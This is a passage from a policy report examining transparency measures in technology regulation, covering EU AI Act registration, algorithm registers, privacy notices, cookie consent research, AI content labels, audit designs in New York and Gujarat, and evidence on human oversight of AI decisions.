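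The Commission's plan to end registration would have left only documentation that authorities could request, and an authority is unlikely to request it for a system it doesn't know about. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the two data protection authorities argued that documentation alone was not enough and that ending registration would encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also expected companies to consult the entries before buying a system, and called the savings of €148,500 a year negligible. Digital rights groups also objected to the plan.

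The shorter form that the European Parliament and Council adopted instead drops two useful fields: the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. The provider still has to name which of the four cases it relies on, so readers will learn that a company considers its hiring tool a narrow procedural task, but not why. A national authority will not be able to tell from the entry whether the tool is on sale in its country.

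Deleting the summary saves providers little work, because they have to write down their reasons anyway, but it could create much more work for inspectors. If a summary takes ten minutes to read and a full assessment takes three hours, an official could read the Commission's estimated 1,485 summaries in about 250 hours and request only the suspicious files. Reading every assessment would take almost 4,500 hours. Deleting the summary matters less if providers would have filled it with stock phrases.

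Registration is therefore still a supporting requirement, but a weaker one than the register in the earlier example of the inspector. Journalists will get even less from it in some of the most sensitive areas, because the public cannot see entries on police and migration systems. The classification rules behind the duty to register do not start until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how often authorities will act on an entry.

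### How complete are government registers?

Older registers show how easily organisations leave systems out. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a format in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the standard became mandatory. The government published a batch of records within weeks, but the total was only 33 by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

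The Netherlands opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or testing. Only 5% of these were in the register, which was not legally compulsory. The register has grown since, but auditors still need an independent count, because a register with hundreds of entries can look complete to someone who has no other list.

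These gaps limit who can use a register and for what. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, built its own list of more than 40 government tools, largely from freedom of information requests. In 2024 it used one to obtain an internal analysis of the UK welfare department's fraud detection software. The software selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. A register entry describing only the software's purpose would not have revealed this, so publishing test results would help outsiders more than publishing longer descriptions.

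California's register of data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data, has been more useful to journalists. The state can fine a broker $200 for each day it fails to register. In August 2025, reporters from CalMatters and The Markup used the register to check the websites of all 499 registered brokers and found that 35 had code that hid their data-deletion pages from search engines. Some brokers removed the code after the reporters contacted them.

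### Do people read privacy notices?

Few people read online terms and privacy policies. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visits to 90 online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with their employers and take their first-born child as payment.

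Shorter notices may not solve the problem. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) showed people different versions of a privacy notice before asking about their sex lives. Simpler wording and a warning-label format hardly changed what people understood or how much they revealed. Participants in this online survey may have trusted the researchers, but the result is still strong evidence against the view that clearer writing is enough.

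Notices can still help regulators by giving them a written statement to compare with a company's behaviour. The period-tracking app Flo promised to keep users' health data private, then shared data about them with companies including Facebook and Google. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission used those promises to accuse Flo of deception, and the company settled.

Notices are more useful to investigators when an organisation does more with data. A data broker's notice gives an investigator something to check. A hairdresser's notice is probably paperwork, because a salon that stores phone numbers for appointments has little to disclose and customers already know why it has their number. The Commission would exempt such businesses only where the relationship is close, the risk is low and customers already have the basic facts. Customers could still ask for more information.

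### How banner design changes consent

Cookie banners are harder to ignore because they often cover part of the page. The Commission assumes that an average user sees about 1,000 banners a year and spends 3.5 seconds on each. Its working document cites an advertising industry survey in which 54% of people often accepted all cookies at random and 26% rejected them all at random. In a 2022 evaluation, only three of 30 national authorities thought the cookie rule worked well.

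Banner design strongly affects what people choose. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues, 2020) tested different banners on 40 people and found that moving the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website and concluded that fewer than one visitor in 1,000 would agree to all third-party cookies if the banner left every box unticked.

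Campaigners use such results to argue that almost nobody wants tracking. *Kill the Cookie Banner!*, a campaign page from the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, claims that up to 90% of people click yes although only about 3% want to be tracked. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to randomise the banners that volunteers saw during ordinary browsing. When the options were equally easy to choose, however, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Hiding an option behind extra clicks had a large effect, while changing the colours had little.

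These figures measure different things. Someone may say in a survey that they dislike tracking and still accept it to read an article, and few people will tick a row of boxes for a website's benefit. The Farronato study also relied on people willing to install a researcher's extension. Together, the studies show that a website can change its consent rate substantially without telling users anything new, but none of them establishes a single true rate.

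Refusing does not always stop the tracking either. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) tested about 97,000 websites popular in the EU and found that 65% of those offering a way to reject cookies probably collected data after a user refused. *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites research in which fewer than 15% of Europe's 10,000 most popular websites had fully compliant banners. It blames weak enforcement and the profit websites make from consent.

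The consent rule can therefore be judged separately from the banner. The rule bars websites from tracking people who have refused, which protects those people if the websites obey. The banner is one way of asking for consent. Replacing it with a better one need not expose anyone to more tracking, but abolishing the rule would let websites track everyone who now refuses.

### Did the GDPR reduce tracking?

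In May 2018, the GDPR introduced a stricter standard for consent and much larger potential fines. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology companies, many of which collect data on visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small companies than Google, so the market became more concentrated for a time. By the end of 2018, the sites used as many outside companies as they had before the law.

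Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2024) found a longer-lasting effect in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. They compared publishers that had to follow the law with publishers that did not, up to the end of 2019, and estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by about four per publisher, or 15%. The two results are compatible if tracking was growing everywhere but grew more slowly under the GDPR.

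The number of trackers is also an imperfect measure of privacy, because one large company can follow a person across thousands of sites. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that collects data for travel websites. After the GDPR, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers. People who refused tracking gained privacy, but the company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, which made them easier to profile.

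None of these studies measures harm. The best evidence on harm comes from a rule Apple introduced in April 2021, which requires iPhone apps to show a short standard prompt asking for permission to track the user. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel, Raval and colleagues, 2023) compared American postcode areas with different shares of iPhone users. It estimated that a 10% higher share led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after the change. iPhone users differ from other people, and fraud may have changed for other reasons in the areas where they live. Still, the study suggests that limiting tracking can prevent losses that people notice.

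Apple's tracking prompt differs from a cookie banner because app developers cannot hide the option to refuse, and when a user refuses, the phone itself withholds the identifier that apps use to follow people. Developers can still try other methods of tracking, but they cannot override the block on that identifier.

### Preferences in the browser

Under the Commission's proposal, people would have set their cookie preferences in the browser, which would have sent each website a machine-readable signal to replace the site's own banner. EDRi's *Privacy Signals* (2026) explains that people could refuse all tracking or consent to particular uses. According to Bruegel, Farronato and her colleagues concluded that people would be better off with choices that apply across websites, partly because they could make those choices at a convenient time.

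Opponents pointed out that consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, and that a browser cannot know what each website will do with the data. Lewiatan (2026), a Polish business confederation, published a joint position arguing that a browser signal may work for refusing consent across all sites but can hardly give valid consent. This is a good objection to automatic consent, but not to automatic refusal, which does not have to be specific.

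California already takes the second approach. Websites there must honour a browser signal that tells them not to sell or share a visitor's data, and the state fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022, partly for ignoring it. iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals* reports that all major browsers must offer such a signal by 1 January 2027. *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) reports that Google called the EU proposal a "proven-failed architecture". An earlier signal, Do Not Track, did fail, but no general law made websites obey it.

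The economic objections are harder to assess. According to Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus*, the associations called the new rules "disproportionate and unworkable" because they would make it harder to obtain consent, although the Commission had exempted media companies from obeying the signal. Bruegel warns instead that many browser makers profit from personal data and could make the settings confusing. Apple's prompt gives some support to this concern about gatekeepers, since the French competition authority fined the company €150 million in 2025 over how it had introduced the prompt.

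In October 2026 the Council rejected the signal. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany and France were among the opponents and feared damage to the European economy. Dachwitz's *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026) attributes the change of course to intensive lobbying and says it was already visible in June. Parliament could still restore the proposal when it adopts its position.

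The one advantage of the Council's alternative is that it would give some websites a reason to drop intrusive tracking. At present, a site that needs a banner for harmless statistics has little reason not to ask for intrusive tracking too. Rijo reports that under the Council's text, websites would no longer need consent to measure advertisements matched to the page rather than to the reader. A site could then avoid the banner by giving up tracking. Sites that earn more from tracking would keep their banners, though, and could ask again four months after a refusal. Someone who visits 50 sites all year and always refuses could face about 150 requests, compared with 100 under the Commission's six-month limit and none from sites that obey a browser signal.

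### Labels for chatbots and AI-generated media

The AI Act's disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, to images, audio, video and text. Cobalt, a law firm, explains that organisations using AI must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text from this duty if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers of older systems had a short grace period to start marking their output.

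People react when they learn that they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned about 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as experienced workers when customers did not know it was a chatbot. When it told them at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and cared less, although its performance was the same. The experiment shows that disclosure changes customers' decisions, but it does not show that disclosure improves them. Today's users may also react less strongly.

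Labels on AI-written content seem to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. That may be reasonable, since the quality of an argument does not depend on whether a machine wrote it.

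Deepfakes are a more serious test of labels because the label contradicts what the viewer sees. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky had participants watch fabricated videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the videos' influence but did not remove it. Some participants who believed a video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. A label may therefore help a victim somewhat, but it cannot replace a ban or the removal of the video.

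Labels can also make people doubt accurate information. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true and false ones alike. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Visibly labelling every text that AI helped to write could therefore reduce trust in true information as well as false, which is a reason to keep the visible labelling duty narrow.

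### When intermediaries do not pass the information on

The machine-readable marks are meant for intermediaries rather than readers. A platform could detect a mark and decide whether to show a label, and a journalist could use it to trace a video. This makes sense because people handle long notices and constant requests poorly, but it works only if the platform keeps the mark and acts on it.

In a test in October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms. The company behind the AI model had attached a standard digital record of the video's origin, but only YouTube told users anything about that origin, and it put the information in the description. Most viewers would have seen what looked like an ordinary video.

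Reporters had an incentive to check California's data brokers because finding a violation gives them a story, whereas a platform may lose viewers by labelling a popular video. Browser makers that sell advertising have a similar conflict of interest over privacy settings. Disclosure to an intermediary is therefore more likely to help users when the intermediary benefits from acting on it or the law requires it to.

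The AI Act requires AI providers to mark AI-generated content but does not require platforms to display the marks they detect. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions labelling deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but leaves them some choice. From January 2027, California requires large platforms to detect such marks and show users the information in them. Researchers could upload the same marked videos in the EU and California and count how often a label appears. If labels appear much more often in California, the EU should consider requiring platforms to display them before it adds further marking duties for AI providers.

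## Independent audits and conformity checks

In most of the documents and disclosures discussed so far, a company describes its own system. An outside auditor can catch errors in that description, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds too many faults may lose a client. A regulator can remove that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, or by having its own staff do the audits.

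### Who checks what under the AI Act

The AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. The provider compares its own system and documents with the requirements, signs a declaration and starts selling. Outside checks before sale are limited to biometric systems, such as face recognition, and some regulated products.

| System | Who does the check | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | Nobody outside the company is involved |
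| Biometric systems that fully follow official standards | The provider, or an outside body if the provider prefers | The provider |
| Other biometric systems | An outside body | The provider, except that a public authority does the check if police or migration authorities will use the system |
| AI in regulated products | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product's own law | The provider |
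| General-purpose models | The developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The AI Office, for its own evaluations |

If the standards for biometric systems are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside check, while providers of hiring tools will still check their own.

The outside bodies, called notified bodies, can run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them, and the provider cannot sell the system without their certificate. National authorities approve and supervise these bodies, but the provider usually picks the body and pays its fees.

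In the United States, staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review AI medical devices themselves. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. Rost rates this system's accountability as strong, partly because the FDA can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. The rating describes the FDA's powers and procedures, not how many injuries its reviews prevent.

### New York's bias audits

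New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and let them ask for an alternative, but it rarely has to provide one.

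The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws. An employer that breaks Local Law 144 risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

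For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

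The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers using identical software can have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing audit may therefore mean the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

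The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, since publishing could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues cite *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), in which auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The same auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

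A later study also casts doubt on the quality of the audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Some auditors had used invented test data, in one case scores from a random number generator, so their results did not measure how a tool treats real applicants. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

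Missing data were more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit with enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

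Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when state auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools.

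Nobody has measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city because of the law, but that helps applicants only if human recruiters are less biased than the software. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

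The law's poor record is weak evidence against audits in general. Employers could decide that they were exempt, choose their own auditor and publish any result without a direct penalty, and the city rarely checked. An audit law without these flaws might work much better.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on audit design comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily needed an outside audit every year. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports, but the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

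*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants and assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept the old system.

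Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that only 41% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

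Duflo and colleagues also found that pollution had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped these readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

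Both groups of plants had compulsory audits by licensed outsiders, so the trial compared two audit designs and did not test the effect of having audits at all. The regulator had considered the old reports too unreliable to use for enforcement. Limits on how long an auditor could serve a client and the threat of losing a licence had not made them reliable enough.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements matter less if plants can keep hiring lenient auditors. The audits also informed actual enforcement. In the year before the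 trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

India has since adopted national rules that provide for random assignment of auditors, certification and a code of conduct, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could still damage the auditors' credibility.

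Companies choose and pay the outside bodies that certify their systems under the AI Act, just as companies in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. The EU could add repeat checks without changing who hires these bodies. For example, a national authority could retest a random tenth of certified systems each year and suspend certifiers whose certificates were often wrong. Self-assessed hiring tools need such checks even more, because no outsider has tested them before sale.

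### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers matters such as how the platform assesses its risks, moderates content and explains its recommendation algorithms. The auditor must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, charge a fee that depends on the result, or have sold the platform related services in the previous year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond. The first reports came out in late 2024.

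These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still hope that the platform will hire it again next year. Gujarat had a stricter limit on repeat business and still received false reports. DSA auditors take a greater risk if they report falsely, because the public can read their reports and the European Commission can investigate the same platform. No study appears to have repeated a sample of DSA audits, so nobody knows how often the auditors' opinions are right.

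Researchers could partly test the audits by comparing the Commission's decisions with what auditors had written about the same duties. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over misleading blue checkmarks and a deficient archive of advertisements. The Commission could also pay auditors centrally, as Gujarat did, since it already charges these platforms a yearly fee for supervision.

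The DSA also gives approved researchers the right to request platform data, which lets them check a platform without working for it. This right is useful only if researchers can get the data. In separate work, Burnat and Davidson found that technical restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta blocked independent verification.

### Why audits and documents have different effects

Burnat and Davidson's model of a seller and its customer helps explain why a company might document its system well and still do little to make it safer. The seller does only the minimum on openness, and its effort to prevent harm follows this rule:

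prevention = (penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (ordinary exposure + audit exposure)

Ordinary exposure is the pressure on the seller from evidence produced by the required openness and the customer's own monitoring. Audit exposure is the added pressure from evidence the seller does not control. In the numerical example, the penalty and the cost are both 1, and the probability of harm is 0.6 minus prevention. When switching is costly and there are no audits, ordinary exposure is 0.23, which gives the 37% probability of harm mentioned earlier.

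In the same equations, an audit exposure of 0.2 lowers the probability of harm to about 19%. The drop is less than the full 20 points because customers monitor a safer system less. An audit exposure of 0.42 or more eliminates the harm. The documents also help, since doubling the minimum standard of openness without any audits lowers the probability of harm to about 25%.

That last result depends on the generous assumption that openness always produces usable evidence. In the model, sellers game the rules only by doing the minimum. If they can also submit stock phrases or flattering test results, as some did in New York, a higher documentation standard will achieve less than the model predicts.

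The model also assumes one seller and one round, so the seller cannot gain or lose a reputation. It assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is and that each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. Most importantly, it defines audit exposure as independent, and Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a captured auditor would add little to it. In their terms, Gujarat's old system had many audits but an audit exposure close to zero. The model therefore gives a reason to make audits independent, but it cannot show that any particular audit is independent.

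### Cost, scarce auditors and unsettled metrics

Honest audits cost more than dishonest ones because the auditor has to do the work. Gujarat's central fund paid almost twice the market price for audits, not counting the cost of repeat visits. For AI, the Commission estimated in 2021 that verification would cost up to €7,500. At €7,500 each, audits would break even if about one in seven prevented a harm worth €50,000. If an audit cost €100,000, each would have to prevent two such harms on average.

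Regulators can save money by auditing a random sample of systems. Suppose a provider would save €50,000 by leaving a fault in its system. If the regulator audits one system in ten and always finds the fault, any fine above €500,000 makes fixing it cheaper on average. If auditors miss half of the faults, the fine has to exceed €1 million. Both amounts are well below the AI Act's maximum for large companies, but a small provider might be unable to pay.

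Auditors are also scarce. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 in New York, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The EU may also have too few outside bodies. Better pay may help, since more auditors applied to join the Gujarat trial than it needed, but it takes years to train people who can test a medical AI system. Random assignment achieves less in a market with only three large firms, especially if all three sell advice to the companies they audit. Until there are more auditors, regulators could reserve them for the systems that can do the most harm.

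The hardest problem is deciding what to measure. A chimney reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat it, but New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems with the law's metrics, its data and the groups it covers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's company sells audit software, so they have an interest in more detailed rules, but Gerchick and colleagues found similar problems.

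Lawmakers can fix several of New York's problems without settling how to define fairness, although some people conclude that compulsory audits should wait until experts agree on the metrics. A law can ban random numbers as test data, require results from the employer's own applicants and put all the reports in one public database. Regulators can also test a metric by giving two auditors the same system and data, and should not base fines on it if the results differ.

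## Human oversight and staff training

An audit tests how a system performs overall, but even a good system gets some individual cases wrong. The AI Act therefore also requires a person to oversee every high-risk system while an organisation uses it. In experiments, reviewers often miss a system's mistakes and overrule some of its correct results. They seem to do better when they have relevant information that the system lacks.

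### What the overseer has to do

The provider must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

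An overseer can prevent harm only if they have enough time, information the system lacks, the competence to disagree with it and the authority to overrule it. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, which left no time to react.

In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even staff with formal authority to overrule an algorithm may not use it if they fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves right.

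### Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, but most of the advice they rejected was correct. They caught about 39% of the AI's errors and rejected about 28% of its correct advice. Even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected an error, their final accuracy would have been only 64%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. More detailed interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad.

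Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct results overruled

At the rates in this experiment, the AI would have to be wrong in more than 42% of cases before the reviewers reduced the total number of errors. The formula counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who catches the few most dangerous ones could still be worth having.

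Testing the oversight duty requires comparing the AI alone with the AI and a human together. Many medical studies instead compare doctors with and without AI, which tests whether AI helps doctors. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

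*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors give in to a wrong answer. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time.

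In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. This suggests that citations can make a wrong answer harder to reject, but the numbers are small and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the study does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

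Reviewers may also fail to correct discrimination, even after a warning. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The last group followed their AI as often as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

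Professionals choosing between two applicants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time. Participants often followed their own preferences rather than obeying the AI blindly, and the fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. In interviews, they said that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

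Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions to build trust, then wrong ones in 12 of 40 cases, so the results do not show how often such errors happen in hospitals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. But the cadets did not have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice, and they differ from the public in more than training.

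*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight that most of the policies require. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it, and Walter (2023) proposed a similar test for the AI Act. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where humans were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

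More capable models make fewer errors, but *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that people may then be more likely to accept the remaining ones without noticing. AI agents may be even harder to oversee because they carry out many steps on their own, and the overseer has to follow the whole series. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

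### How often officials overrule a system

In most of these experiments, reviewers had only the information given to the AI, but an official may have more. The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software that calculates a risk score from administrative records, while staff also hear what the caller reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

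*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. If staff had always followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases they sent for investigation would have been 20%. Their actual decisions reduced it to 9%. This is some of the best evidence that human oversight can be an effective safeguard.

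Staff in Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely overruled their software. It sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get, and staff changed the result in fewer than one in 100 cases. *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) attributes this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The staff had formal authority to overrule it but lacked several of the other conditions.

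People who overrule an algorithm more often do not necessarily make better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the US bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that, at 15 companies that tested job applicants, managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. In hospitals, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, but many alerts were irrelevant to the patient.

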